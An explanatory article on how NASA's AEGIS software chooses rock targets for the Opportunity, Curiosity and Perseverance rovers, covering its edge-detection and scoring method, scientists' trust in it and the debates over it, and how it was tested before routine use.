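# How Mars rover scientists came to trust and use AEGIS, the software that picks science targets

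## Why Mars rovers were given software that chooses science targets

AEGIS, short for Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science, is software that lets a Mars rover pick rocks to photograph or analyse before anyone on Earth has seen them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built it. The software takes a picture of the ground with one of the rover's cameras, finds rocks in the picture by their outlines, ranks them by criteria that the mission's scientists set in advance, and points an instrument at the top-ranked one. A second mode, pointing refinement, corrects small errors of aim at a target that people have already chosen. Three rovers have run AEGIS, and JPL gives these dates:

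- Opportunity: first use in 2010, choosing targets for the rover's panoramic camera.
- Curiosity: routine use since May 2016, choosing targets for the ChemCam laser instrument.
- Perseverance: first use on 18 May 2022, choosing targets for SuperCam, ChemCam's successor.

Software that chooses science targets is useful because rovers, under their daily schedule, are regularly parked and able to work in places no human has looked at yet.

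### One sol on Mars

Mission staff count time in sols, Martian days of about 24 hours 40 minutes. Nobody steers a rover live. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between the planets, according to *ChemCam Activities and Discoveries during the Nominal Mission of Mars Science Laboratory* by Maurice, Clegg and colleagues. Most of the delay in commanding a rover, though, comes from the timetable of the orbiters that relay its data and the working hours of the people who write its commands.

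*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a typical driving day, Curiosity's sol 780, in the autumn of 2014. The commands for the whole sol arrived in a morning radio window that closed at 10:00 Mars time. The rover first did housekeeping on its stored data, while heaters warmed the camera mast and ChemCam cooled down to improve its readings. It then spent a block of time on science, taking a set of ChemCam laser shots on one target, a colour picture of that target for context, and several wider mosaics. Scientists typically choose the targets for this block from images the rover took at the end of its previous drive. After that the rover drove, stopping on the way to take pictures, and photographed its new surroundings when it arrived.

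An orbiter then passed overhead and relayed data to Earth. The team calls this the decisional pass, because it is the last relay whose data reaches the planners before their next shift begins. At that stage of the mission, a planning shift lasted about ten hours, and the rover could normally receive the resulting commands only in its next morning window. The post-drive period is the hours after the drive when the rover can work but scientists have not yet seen where it is. The sol 780 plan included another science block in that period, and ChemCam cooled down a second time for it, but the team had to decide what went into the block before the drive.

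A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that works through the Martian night has to start its shift 40 minutes later every day. The Curiosity team did this for the first three months, then stopped because it wore people out. Since then, there have been stretches when the rover's end-of-day data reaches Earth too late for anyone to write new commands by the next Martian morning. Planners call the sols lost this way restricted sols. On weekends and holidays, a single uplink plan, the set of commands sent in one transmission, also has to cover several sols. If the rover drives on the first of them, it spends the rest at a place nobody has seen yet.

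Gaines and colleagues tried to measure the loss by reviewing 67 sols from three of Curiosity's campaigns in 2014 and 2015, before the rover had AEGIS. On 12 of those sols, the team achieved little towards the campaign's goals because it had no data from the end of a drive earlier in the same plan. The researchers also added up the unused energy and the time the rover's computer was awake but doing nothing productive. They estimated that these would have supported another 72, 62 and 70 hours of campaign work over campaigns of 19, 24 and 24 sols, or roughly three hours per sol.

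Target-choosing software could probably recover less than three hours. The figure includes idle time from any part of the sol, some of which had other causes, such as the safety margins that planners put around each activity and the work of writing and checking commands. The study also focused on driving and remote-observation campaigns and left out drilling campaigns. Several of the researchers, including Gaines and Tara Estlin, worked on AEGIS. But they based their count on activity plans and rover telemetry, and they judged that dependence on decisions from Earth was perhaps the largest drag on productivity they found, with restricted sols its worst form. They also interviewed thirteen members of the operations team, and one suggestion from the interviews was to let the rover add activities by itself when it had resources to spare.

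### Instruments that have to hit something

A wide-angle camera is nearly as useful in the post-drive period as at other times. Curiosity's navigation cameras each cover about 45 degrees, and a panorama of an unknown place is useful wherever the rover has stopped. Instruments that see only a small patch of ground are harder to use then, because somebody has to choose the patch.

Opportunity's instrument of this kind was the panoramic camera, Pancam. Despite its name, it has a fairly narrow view. It photographs a scene through filters at different wavelengths, which helps scientists identify the minerals in rocks. In its runs on Opportunity, AEGIS collected 13-filter colour images of individual rocks (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014, *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*).

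ChemCam, on Curiosity, has to be aimed far more precisely. It uses laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS), in which a laser pulse vaporises a speck of rock and spectrometers identify the elements in it from the light that the hot vapour gives off. The laser reaches targets from about 2 to 7 metres away. In tests before launch, the spot it left grew from 0.35 millimetres wide at the near end of that range to 0.55 millimetres at the far end. A small telescopic camera, the remote micro-imager, shows where the shots landed. Its field of view is about one degree, which at 3 metres covers a circle about 6 centimetres wide.

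SuperCam, on Perseverance, has an upgraded version of the same laser and camera, and adds Raman and infrared spectroscopy to help identify minerals as well as elements. It too must be aimed at a specific target.

Scientists normally aim ChemCam's laser using images from the navigation cameras. Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that these images can't be used for targeting once the rover has driven to a new spot. The team must then either wait for new images, which delays the next drive, or leave the new spot without measuring it.

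Even with a fresh image, ChemCam can miss a small target. Maurice and colleagues put its pointing accuracy at within 2 milliradians in either direction, about three times better than the mission had required, but at 3 metres that is still an error of up to 6 millimetres. The calcium sulfate veins that cross many of the rocks on Curiosity's route, and that carry evidence about ancient groundwater, are often less than 5 millimetres wide. Pointing refinement is meant for targets like these. It requires less trust from the scientists than letting software choose a rock at an unseen site, because they have already picked the target.

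### What the teams did with the time before

The rover team mostly used the period after a drive for work that needed no aiming. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) lists wide panoramas, pictures of the sun and sky for atmospheric studies, and analyses with the chemistry laboratories inside the rover's body. All of these were scientifically useful, but none provided close-up chemistry of the new ground.

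The ChemCam team found a partial way round this, called blind targeting. On certain sols, after a drive, the mast swung to a preset position and the laser fired at whatever was there. Maurice and colleagues describe the position as a point about 3 metres away, directly to the rover's right. The team did this often enough that the instrument's records for its first 801 sols contain a surplus of targets at around 3 metres. The shots ran in lines of 5, 10 or 20 points. Including the time the laser needed to warm up and cool down, a line of 5 points took about half an hour and a line of 20 about an hour.

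Blind targeting was reasonable for its stated purpose, a statistical survey of soils and other surface materials along the route. Scientists who pick targets by eye favour what they can see clearly, and aiming at a fixed angle avoids that bias. Half of ChemCam's targets in that first period lay within 3 metres, and Maurice and colleagues suspected that the resolution of the navigation images had biased the selection.

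Aiming at a preset angle was a poor way to study rocks, though. "Half the time it would just hit soil," Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, recalled in the JPL press release *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). He added that the soil data was useful but that rocks interested the scientists much more. "Half" is a round figure from someone with a reason to promote AEGIS, but nobody seems to dispute the general point. Soil covers much of the ground, so an instrument aimed at a preset angle will often hit it.

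So AEGIS was used where the alternatives were a blind shot, an observation that needed no target, or nothing. Scientists kept choosing targets for the block before each drive, and AEGIS did not replace their selections. According to *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, a caption JPL published with an early Curiosity example, most ChemCam targets still came from scientists' discussions. This affects how to interpret AEGIS's later results, because software can do much better than a blind shot and still fall well short of a geologist.

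### Trust, reliance and calibration

A scientist who puts an AEGIS run into a plan agrees to use rover time, energy and data volume on a rock that the scientist has not seen. This closely fits the standard definition of trust in automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which for AEGIS means putting the software into the plan and using what it selects.

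People can trust a system without relying on it. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Suppose a geologist who has seen AEGIS pick good bedrock ten times in a row wants it in the next plan, but the battery is too low. The geologist may well still trust AEGIS as much as before, but an observer counting AEGIS runs would see no reliance that day.

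People can also rely on automation too much, or neglect or under-use automation that would have helped. These errors are usually called misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both errors are possible with AEGIS, though the stakes are lower. A team would over-use it by accepting its picks in place of their own judgement in terrain where it tends to choose the wrong rock. If AEGIS would have found the bedrock they wanted, but they kept firing without knowing what they would hit, they would be under-using it.

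Calibration lies between the two, and Lee and See define it as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour, and means that people rely on the software to the extent, and in the situations, that its reliability warrants. Lee and See separate calibration from specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode of a system rather than the whole. A scientist could sensibly rely on AEGIS to correct the aim at a vein and be much more careful about letting it choose a target alone, or the other way round, and an overall rate of use would not show the difference.

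The missions have published a fair amount about how often AEGIS ran and what it selected. These records show that scientists relied on the software, but they are weak evidence that scientists trusted it. According to JPL's 2017 account, Curiosity used AEGIS on almost every drive when there was enough power, so the count depends partly on how often the rover drove and what else needed the energy. More importantly, a bad pick did little harm. If the alternative is a shot at a preset angle, even a scientist who thinks AEGIS is only somewhat better than chance should run it every time.

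Stronger evidence of trust would come from cases where scientists gave something up by relying on AEGIS, for instance by dropping a target of their own or driving away from a site because of what it had measured. Asking the scientists would give the most direct evidence, but no survey of rover scientists' trust in AEGIS appears to have been published. Most of the recorded remarks about how scientists regarded it come from the engineers and scientists who built it.

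## How AEGIS chooses a target

Every AEGIS run follows the same sequence, and the mission's scientists set most of the numbers that control it. Opportunity's version was the simplest, and the versions on later rovers kept its basic steps.

### Finding outlines

Before a drive, the planners decide where the navigation camera will point once the rover has stopped, usually at ground where they expect rocks. AEGIS searches the resulting picture, called the source image, which on Opportunity was a greyscale frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The planners could limit the search to rectangles within the frame, for instance to leave out the rover's arm or wheel tracks.

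AEGIS searches images with an algorithm called Rockster, short for Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping. *Using a Multicore Processor for Rover Autonomous Science* (Bornstein, Estlin and colleagues, 2011) describes its steps. Rockster first smooths the image, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 5-by-5 block around it, so that isolated specks don't count as edges. It then measures how sharply the brightness changes at each point, both horizontally and vertically. It keeps the points where the change is sharper than on either side, drops the faint ones unless they connect to strong ones, and joins the rest into lines. These steps closely resemble the Canny edge detector, a standard method from 1986.

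These lines do not reliably show where the rocks are. The horizon produces a long line, and texture on the rocks and soil produces many short ones. Where lines meet, the algorithm may have followed the wrong branch. Where a rock is about as bright as the soil behind it, the algorithm finds no edge, so the rock's outline has a gap.

Rockster therefore cuts the lines into gently curving fragments, then adds new pieces to bridge the gaps between fragments whose ends lie close together. The last step, flooding, finds the areas that the fragments enclose. Bornstein and colleagues compare it to pouring water into the picture from the sides. The water can't cross a fragment, so it stays out of any fully enclosed area. After Rockster cleans up stray pixels, the outlines of the dry areas become the candidates.

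If even one gap in a boulder's outline stays open, the boulder floods and drops off the list, even if a person could easily see it. Anything with a closed border can become a candidate, including a small crater or a patch of soil. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* that outcrop suits the method better than one might expect. Bedrock is often flush with the ground, so software that looked for jumps in depth would tend to miss it, but bedrock usually differs in brightness from the loose soil around it. Thin soil cover breaks up its edges, but the gap-filling step rejoins many of them.

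A false detection can waste an observation, so the engineers typically ran Rockster in a mode that produces fewer false detections but also finds fewer real rocks. AEGIS may therefore pass over a rock that fits the scientists' preferences because Rockster never detected it as a candidate.

### Measuring and filtering the candidates

AEGIS next calculates a set of numbers for each outline. On Opportunity they covered four properties:

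- **Size:** the number of pixels inside the outline, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it, or the axes of the ellipse that fits it best.
- **Brightness:** the average grey value of the pixels. The software also calculated how the values were spread, as a rough proxy for texture.
- **Shape:** the eccentricity of the ellipse, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer, and a ruggedness score, the square of the perimeter divided by the area. A circle has a ruggedness of about 12.6 and a square 16, while a jagged outline can have far more.
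- **Position:** where the outline lies in the picture.

Geologists care about these numbers because they may indicate other properties of a rock. Reflectance, for example, can give clues to a rock's minerals, but AEGIS measures only how bright the rock looks, which shade reduces. Even so, brightness helps to distinguish flat outcrop from rocks that stick up, which generally look darker because their sides are shaded. Size was a cruder measure because AEGIS on Opportunity had no distances when it ranked its candidates, so a pebble near the wheels and a boulder far away could come out the same size.

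The scientists could also set a filter to remove candidates whose value for a given property was above or below a threshold. They used it mainly to remove tiny outlines, which are often false detections, and objects in the distant background. AEGIS could also ignore outlines that overlapped the rover's deck, and later versions exclude targets that would be unsafe for the laser or its optics. If no candidates remain, the rover skips the observation, even though the planners have already set aside time and power for it.

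### The score

On Opportunity, AEGIS ranked the surviving candidates with a short formula:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two of the measured properties. Each α is +1 or −1 and determines whether high or low values are better. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second property counts compared with the first, and at β = 0 only the first counts. AEGIS chooses the candidate with the highest f. The Opportunity team called this set of preferences a target signature.

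An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2010), lists how AEGIS scored rocks in its first five runs on Mars. On sol 2172, the score was the radius of the rock's inscribed circle minus 0.5 times its albedo (the paper's term for brightness), so the team was asking for large, dark rocks. The other four runs used the radius alone.

The limit of two properties came from the command the engineers used for AEGIS, not from geology. Earlier versions of AEGIS accepted any number. To avoid building a new version of the flight software, the engineers reused a command from an existing program that looked for dust devils. That command had 33 slots for settings, and AEGIS needed many of them for other things.

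An invented example shows how the weight affects the choice. Suppose the scientists ask for large, light rocks, so both α values are +1. There are three candidates, and their size and brightness are each scaled from 0 to 1 because it makes little sense to add a radius in pixels to a grey value.

| Candidate | Size | Brightness | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **1.05** | 1.20 |
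| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | **1.40** |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

At β = 0.5 AEGIS would pick A, the big dark rock, and at β = 1 it would pick B, the small light one. All three candidates tie at β = 2/3, so moving the weight from 0.65 to 0.70 changes the target. C never wins outright because it is exactly halfway between A and B on both properties, which makes its score always the average of theirs. Yet a geologist asked for a rock that was both large and light might well choose C.

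Once AEGIS has chosen a rock, it marks the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline, a point that lies on the rock even if the rock is crescent-shaped. On Opportunity, another onboard program then took a stereo pair of images to work out the distance to that point, and the mast turned to centre the target in Pancam's view. Pancam took pictures about 4 degrees wide through the filters the planners had chosen. The rover also reported the positions of up to ten top-ranked candidates. Data volume was too tight to send their outlines, so scientists couldn't see how Rockster had divided up the scene.

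The software ran on a 20 MHz processor. The engineers had to cut the detector's memory use from 64 megabytes to 4, and Bornstein and colleagues report that Rockster often took 10 to 15 minutes on Mars. The planners could set a time limit, and a run that reached it ended without a target. The software also stopped early if a picture contained more edges than it could handle, so a scene full of rocks could result in no target.

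### Changes for Curiosity

ChemCam's laser has a limited range, so AEGIS on Curiosity needed to know how far away each candidate was before choosing. The software calculates these distances from its source image, which is a stereo pair. According to Estlin and colleagues' 2014 account of the design, the distances let AEGIS estimate a rock's true size and let the team filter out anything beyond the laser's reach.

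The same design removed the limit of two properties, so the score became a weighted sum of as many properties as the scientists wanted, each with its own sign and weight. The team could also apply several target signatures in one run. According to *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015), the planners could filter and rank the same candidates as many times as they liked. A run took four to eight commands, plus those for the laser. The team expected to measure about three rocks per run. For each rock, the software would use the size of the laser's raster, its grid of measurement points, to calculate a starting point that centred the grid on the target.

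Francis and Estlin (2018) describe the ranking differently, saying that AEGIS ranks targets by how similar they are to an optimum set of properties defined by the science team. They give no formula, and this may just be a loose description of the weighted sum. But if they mean it literally, it can change the result. In the invented example, if the ideal rock has a size and brightness of 1 and similarity is measured as straight-line distance from that ideal, C is 0.50 away, B 0.51 and A 0.71, so C, the compromise candidate, narrowly wins. Scientists could also set an ideal in the middle of the range, such as a medium-sized rock, which a simple preference for "more" or "less" can't express.

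Francis and Estlin call the combined settings for imaging, target-finding, filtering and ranking a scene profile. A profile therefore covers more than a target signature, and it also affects which outlines Rockster finds.

The 2014 design had an optional second way of finding targets, TextureCam, which would have come closer to recognising materials. People label the pixels in training images by surface type, and the program learns which patterns of light and dark go with each type. The engineers planned to include it only if space and memory allowed. Francis and Estlin mention only Rockster as the detector on Opportunity and Curiosity.

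Pointing refinement applies the same method to a much smaller picture. If scientists want to measure a narrow mineral vein, they select it in images they already have and command the observation as usual. On Mars, the mast turns to the commanded position and ChemCam's remote micro-imager takes a picture. Rockster outlines the features in it, then AEGIS ranks them by the type of target the team has specified, often bright veins, and calculates the small correction needed to centre the laser's grid on the top one. JPL attributes the usual pointing error to slack in the motors, temperature changes, settling of the rover and the limits of stereo vision. Without refinement, the team often had to wait for a close-up to reach Earth, correct the aim and try again in the next set of commands, sometimes more than once.

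The correction may still land on the wrong vein. In a January 2016 interview with Photonics & Imaging Technology, Estlin said that AEGIS would find all the veins it could, but could not identify which one the scientists had meant. The team hoped to fix this in a later version by sending the rover a compact copy of the image with the vein marked. The error is fairly small in any case, because the micro-imager covers only a small patch of rock that people have chosen. Curiosity can also combine the two modes, choosing a rock in a navigation image and then refining the aim in a close-up of it, according to Francis and colleagues' account of the 2015 installation.

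Curiosity's processor runs at 133 MHz, and the mission limited AEGIS to 16 megabytes of memory. A refinement run takes about 95 seconds, according to JPL. A full run on a navigation image takes 150 to 450 seconds, and the time rises almost in proportion to the number of targets found. In the engineers' tests, a quad-core desktop computer processed a typical image in less than a second. The runs on Mars are still short compared with a science block of an hour or more, so run time was probably a minor obstacle to using AEGIS on Curiosity.

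### Changes for Perseverance

Perseverance's version of AEGIS still uses Rockster, and most of its changes concern timing. Curiosity measures a target as soon as AEGIS chooses it, but Perseverance can wait hours. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how AEGIS selects one or more targets and records coordinates for the centre of each, which SuperCam can use to aim immediately or later. JPL says that the rover keeps these coordinates while it sleeps, so it can choose rocks soon after a drive and measure them when power and temperature suit the instrument better.

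The stored coordinates are valid only if the rover's wheels and arm have not moved since AEGIS chose the target. If either has moved, the software rejects the target and the observation is lost, so planners have to avoid scheduling such movements between the choice and the measurement.

AEGIS on Perseverance can also use a picture the rover has already taken instead of taking a new one. Postponing the stereo calculation saves about another 120 seconds per run. The software can also use images from the hazard cameras to find targets within reach of the arm. Feedback from images and from sensors in the mast's joints reduces the pointing error to about 1 milliradian.

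SuperCam can focus itself, but it needs a reasonable estimate of the target's distance to start from, so AEGIS rejects candidates whose stereo distance estimate is unreliable. It also rejects those too small to hold the instrument's grid of points. For each run, planners generally only have to choose the direction of the source image and check a few settings. They could change the scene profile with every plan, but Francis and colleagues report that one robust profile can serve for long periods over varied terrain.

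### How far a scientist can predict the choice

Scientists can describe a scene profile's criteria in a sentence, and if they dislike the results they can change the profile in the next plan. No step from outline to score is random, so the same picture with the same settings should produce the same target. Keeping one profile for months also gives a team time to learn which targets it tends to produce. In these respects, AEGIS is much easier to understand than software trained on examples to pick targets.

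A particular pick is harder to predict, because scientists know the rule when they approve a run but haven't seen the candidates. As the invented example shows, a small difference in weight or brightness can decide between two closely ranked targets. Scientists can reasonably predict the kind of rock AEGIS will favour, as long as that kind looks different from everything else in view in a greyscale picture.

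That condition often holds, but it depends on the terrain. Estlin explained in the 2016 interview that the engineers asked scientists which rocks they wanted, then looked for visible properties those rocks tended to share. They might ask for light pieces with smooth borders to find bedrock, or for darker pieces near a crater, where scientists may want rocks thrown out by the impact. Perseverance's default profile similarly favours light-toned outcrop, because bedrock there is usually lighter than the regolith, the loose material around it. Where the bedrock isn't lighter, or where shadows darken the rocks, the same setting can favour the soil, and AEGIS has sometimes picked it.

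The method doesn't suit some things that geologists look for. Layering may have no border that Rockster can close, and Estlin said the algorithm wasn't designed for it. The score also doesn't account for rock type, so a meteorite and an ordinary lump of basalt with the same size, brightness and shape would get the same score. AEGIS doesn't compare a rock with those the rover has measured before, so it ranks the tenth example of a familiar rock as high as the first and doesn't favor unusual rocks.

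In *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers*, Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues proposed extending AEGIS with separate tools for these jobs. One would detect layers and measure their direction, and another would find the boundary between two rock units. To detect novelty, they tested programs that learn from earlier images what is ordinary and flag whatever doesn't fit. A review, *AI for Science in Space* (2026), still describes a similar division of work, in which a profile makes the first choice of target manageable for software and scientists decide whether a familiar rock type or an unexpected result deserves a second look.

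## Scientists' early objections and the role AEGIS was given

Some of Curiosity's scientists hesitated when the engineers installed AEGIS, Raymond Francis recalled in 2017 in Government Executive's *The Mars Robot Making Decisions on Its Own*. He said some people felt that the point of the mission was to give scientists a view of Mars, so computers shouldn't be choosing what to study. For them, he said, "the wisdom of the human being is what matters here".

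Almost everything known about the objection comes from that one remark. Francis introduced the sceptics' reasoning with "I think", and he didn't say who they were, how many there were, how long their doubts lasted, or whether anyone had argued against installing the software. No sceptical scientist seems to have published their own account, so the doubters could have been two people or a large part of the team.

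### The case for human judgement

The objection is reasonable, however many people held it. Suppose two geologists disagree about whether a dark layer is lava or mudstone. They will want to measure whichever rock would settle the question, which may not be the largest or brightest in view. AEGIS could easily pick a rock that fits its settings perfectly but doesn't help answer the question. Arguing over targets also makes people explain what they expect to learn from each measurement, and lets a colleague point out that the rover analysed the same kind of rock last week.

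AEGIS also searches for what the scientists already know they want. Francis later worked on this problem with Wagstaff and other colleagues. *Novelty-driven onboard targeting for Mars rovers* tested five ways of ranking targets by how much they differed from what the rover had seen before. All five found far more novel targets than picking the best match to the current science objectives did. This result is partly built into the test, since the researchers scored the methods on novelty and only those five ranked targets by it. But it supports the sceptics' point that a rover following preset criteria will tend to miss surprises.

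A poor pick also uses rover time and power that the planners could have given to another activity, and its results compete with other data for space in the relay to Earth.

### How far the developers' reply holds

Francis answered that "AEGIS is running during periods when humans can't do this job at all." This is true in the hours just after a drive. AEGIS isn't overriding anyone's choice then, and even a mediocre pick is likely to be better than a blind shot or not using the laser. The argument is strongest when the rover will drive on before the team can send new commands, because then people never get to choose a target at that stop.

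This argument is less convincing when the rover is staying where it is. People can't choose a rock that afternoon, but they can choose one for the next sol, so AEGIS only saves them time. In their 2015 paper on the Curiosity version, Estlin and colleagues pointed out that targets chosen from Earth take time out of the next day's plan, while usable time after the drive goes to waste. Still, a scientist could reasonably prefer to wait a day and choose the target carefully.

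The time after a drive often has other uses, which the reply leaves out. The rover can do work that needs no aiming, or save the energy for the next sol. If an AEGIS run uses power that the team needed for a panorama, or for a target that people would have picked the next morning (an issue that came up later on Perseverance), it does displace a human choice. Measuring a rock may not have been the best use of the power, even if nobody could have picked one that afternoon.

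People still make that decision, however, because the planners choose whether to put an AEGIS run into the plan and can weigh it against the alternatives. A scientist who accepts Francis's reply agrees that software may choose the rock once people have decided that measuring one is worthwhile, which is a much smaller concession than letting software choose the rover's activities for the afternoon.

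Francis also compared AEGIS to cruise control. A computer is good at holding a car's speed to the nearest kilometre an hour, he told Government Executive, but people should choose where to drive. The comparison suits pointing refinement very well but target selection less well. In target selection, the scientists choose a kind of rock and AEGIS chooses the particular one, so the software makes part of the choice that the comparison leaves to people. The sceptics were presumably worried about target selection.

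### Earlier tests with geologists

The developers had been thinking about scientists' reluctance for more than a decade. AEGIS grew out of a JPL research project called OASIS, the Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System, which began in the early 2000s. Robert Anderson, a planetary geologist, led its science team, and Francis and Estlin say that several planetary geologists helped design the software.

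One of the software's first aims, more radical than choosing targets, was to decide which pictures a rover would send home when it had taken more than it could transmit. Castaño, Anderson and colleagues (2003), in *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission*, expected that science teams would be "extremely reluctant" to use this without extensive testing on the ground. This was the engineers' prediction, so it isn't independent evidence of what scientists thought. Such reluctance would have been understandable, because scientists might never see the pictures that the software ranked low.

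To win acceptance, the researchers planned to compare the software's rankings with those of expert geologists. They built a website where planetary geologists anywhere in the world could rank sets of images by priority and explain their choices. The researchers would use standard statistics for comparing rankings to measure first how consistent the experts were with each other, and then how closely the software matched them. The first step matters because software can't agree with every expert if the experts disagree. This was probably the most relevant test of the human-judgement objection, but the 2003 paper describes only the method, without detailed results.

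It does include one example from August 2002, when a team of geologists remotely operated a test rover called FIDO in the desert near Flagstaff, Arizona, as if it were on Mars. The geologists missed a piece of petrified wood in one of the rover's images. The researchers later ran a program for detecting unusual rocks on 178 rocks from 25 of the images, and it ranked the image with the wood sixth. Six images chosen at random from the 25 would have had a 24% chance of including the wood.

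The example shows that experts working from images can miss something important, which weakens any argument that assumes they won't. But it is a single case, and the researchers knew about the wood when they chose to present the example. The program that found the wood is not part of AEGIS.

### Comparison with blind sampling

The OASIS researchers also compared automatic targeting with blind sampling, the method that AEGIS later replaced on Curiosity. In *Automated Target Selection for Opportunistic Rover Science*, Castano, Estlin and colleagues used 65 images from a colour panorama that the rover Spirit had taken on Mars. In each image, the software selected up to five points that it classified as rock. Of the 285 points, 257 were on rocks. Of the 28 misses, 16 were on the rover's own tracks and 7 were on shadows next to rocks.

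Rocks covered 12% of the scene, so random points would have hit a rock about 12% of the time. The researchers report 92% and a nearly ninefold improvement, but 257 out of 285 is 90%, about seven and a half times the random rate. The software also did much better than two simpler methods. One marked every pixel above a certain brightness as rock, and even with the best threshold for each image, only 28% of all the pixels it marked were rock. The other sorted pixels into two groups by colour and averaged 38% on the ten images the researchers tried.

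This is good evidence that the software could find rocks, but how much it improves on blind targeting depends heavily on the ground. Francis estimated that Curiosity's blind shots hit rock about half the time, and at that rate even perfect software could only double the hits. The test also counted every rock as a success. A geologist might have found many of the 257 uninteresting, and the researchers didn't ask one to choose targets in the same images for comparison.

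In *OASIS*, Castano, Estlin and colleagues went a step further and set the software to look for white rocks while the rover drove. They made ten runs with FIDO in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area, and brought in some whiter rocks because most of those in the yard are dark. The rover passed 40 of these targets at close range, and the software raised no false alarms. The paper reports that the software found 36 of them, but also gives a detection rate of 85% and six misses, which would mean 34. The rocks it missed had each appeared in only one or two images.

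This was an easy test of judgement because a white rock stands out in a dark yard. It mainly showed that the software could carry out every step on a real rover, from detecting a rock that fitted a description to changing the rover's plan and taking a closer picture.

These numbers also don't transfer directly to AEGIS, because it used a different program to find rocks. Castano, Estlin and colleagues write in *Onboard Autonomous Rover Science* that the project used RockFinder for targeting because it rarely mistook other things for rocks, and that they considered Rockster better for jobs where a few false rocks did little harm. AEGIS later used Rockster for targeting anyway, with settings that reduced false detections. Judging how well AEGIS would choose targets on Mars therefore required new tests of AEGIS itself.

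### Demand from scientists

While some scientists hesitated, others wanted more autonomy. In *Current Results from a Rover Science Data Analysis System*, Castano, Judd and colleagues (2005) reported that scientists were starting to ask for "smarter" rovers, citing a November 2004 lecture by Steve Squyres, who led the science payload on Spirit and Opportunity. Both rovers had by then lasted far beyond their planned 90 days, and the researchers mentioned the expense of maintaining a full team and the physical and mental toll on staff and their families. Two years later, the OASIS researchers wrote that scientists were "warming up" to the possible benefits of autonomy, which suggests that some had been unenthusiastic before.

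Scientists also used some of the project's tools. One was RockIT, a program that showed geologists the rock outlines the software had drawn and let them correct mistakes. Matt Golombek, a JPL scientist from outside the OASIS team, and colleagues used it to compare the sizes of rocks along Spirit's route. Relying on the software this way was fairly safe because the geologists could check every outline before using the data.

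The clearest demand for AEGIS came from the ChemCam team, led by Roger Wiens of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The developers say the team asked for the software. The team had been involved since at least the FIDO tests, which *Onboard Autonomous Rover Science* described in 2007, several years before Curiosity launched. In those tests, the rover drove to its stopping place for the day, photographed its surroundings and picked rocks to examine. A camera with a narrow view stood in for ChemCam's laser. The software favoured larger rocks, which Castano and colleagues say ChemCam's principal investigator had suggested.

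Wiens also co-authored the 2015 paper by Estlin and colleagues, which is the closest thing to a first-hand statement from a senior ChemCam scientist before AEGIS went into use. Its complaints about blind shots that hit soil and veins that took several attempts are practical, and come from a team that wanted more and better data from its instrument.

The ChemCam team had more to gain from AEGIS than most of its colleagues. Every successful run gave the team another measurement, while scientists who worked mainly with other instruments might see AEGIS only as competition for power and time. These scientists may have been hesitant, so the ChemCam team's enthusiasm doesn't show what Curiosity's scientists as a whole thought.

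### What the missions let AEGIS do

The missions gave AEGIS much less authority than OASIS was designed to have. OASIS could interrupt a drive, take the rover closer to an interesting rock, rearrange the day's plan and decide which pictures to send home first. AEGIS can't do any of these things, and it runs only when the planners schedule it.

This narrower role probably made AEGIS easier for sceptics to accept, but that wasn't the developers' only reason for narrowing it. They left the planning software out on Opportunity because it needed too much computing power, and Estlin and colleagues hoped to bring it back in a later version.

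The scientists also kept control of the criteria for choosing targets. In the summer of 2016, AEGIS on Curiosity was looking for outcrop, according to Astronomy's *How does Mars rover Curiosity's new AI system work?* (2016). Francis told Science Friday in *Curiosity Gets An AI Upgrade* (2017) that the science team had asked for this preference. He added that in May 2016 his team had handed AEGIS over to the scientists as a tool to use "as they saw fit". Any remaining sceptics could therefore argue against using it each time the team made a plan.

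## Tests and staged permission before routine use

Before scientists could decide whether to use AEGIS, its engineers had to convince each mission that it wouldn't damage the rover. The missions settled this question before the separate one of whether AEGIS would pick good rocks. They tested the software on Earth, then permitted its use on Mars in small steps.

### Opportunity

In 2007, JPL engineers proposed two programs for the Spirit and Opportunity mission. AEGIS would pick science targets, and CASPER would let a rover rearrange its own plan. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mission approved AEGIS but not CASPER. JPL did not put an onboard planner in control on Perseverance until October 2023.

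Estlin and colleagues tested the Opportunity version in layers. The lowest was 348 unit tests, each checking one small piece of the program. When the engineers found a bug, they wrote a test that failed because of it, fixed the bug, and kept the test in case the bug came back. The next layer, regression tests, ran the whole program on 246 navigation images from the two rovers. The engineers chose images of many kinds of terrain, including dunes, craters, cobbles and outcrop, to avoid tuning the software too closely to one kind. Some settings had to be right before the upload because nobody could change them afterwards.

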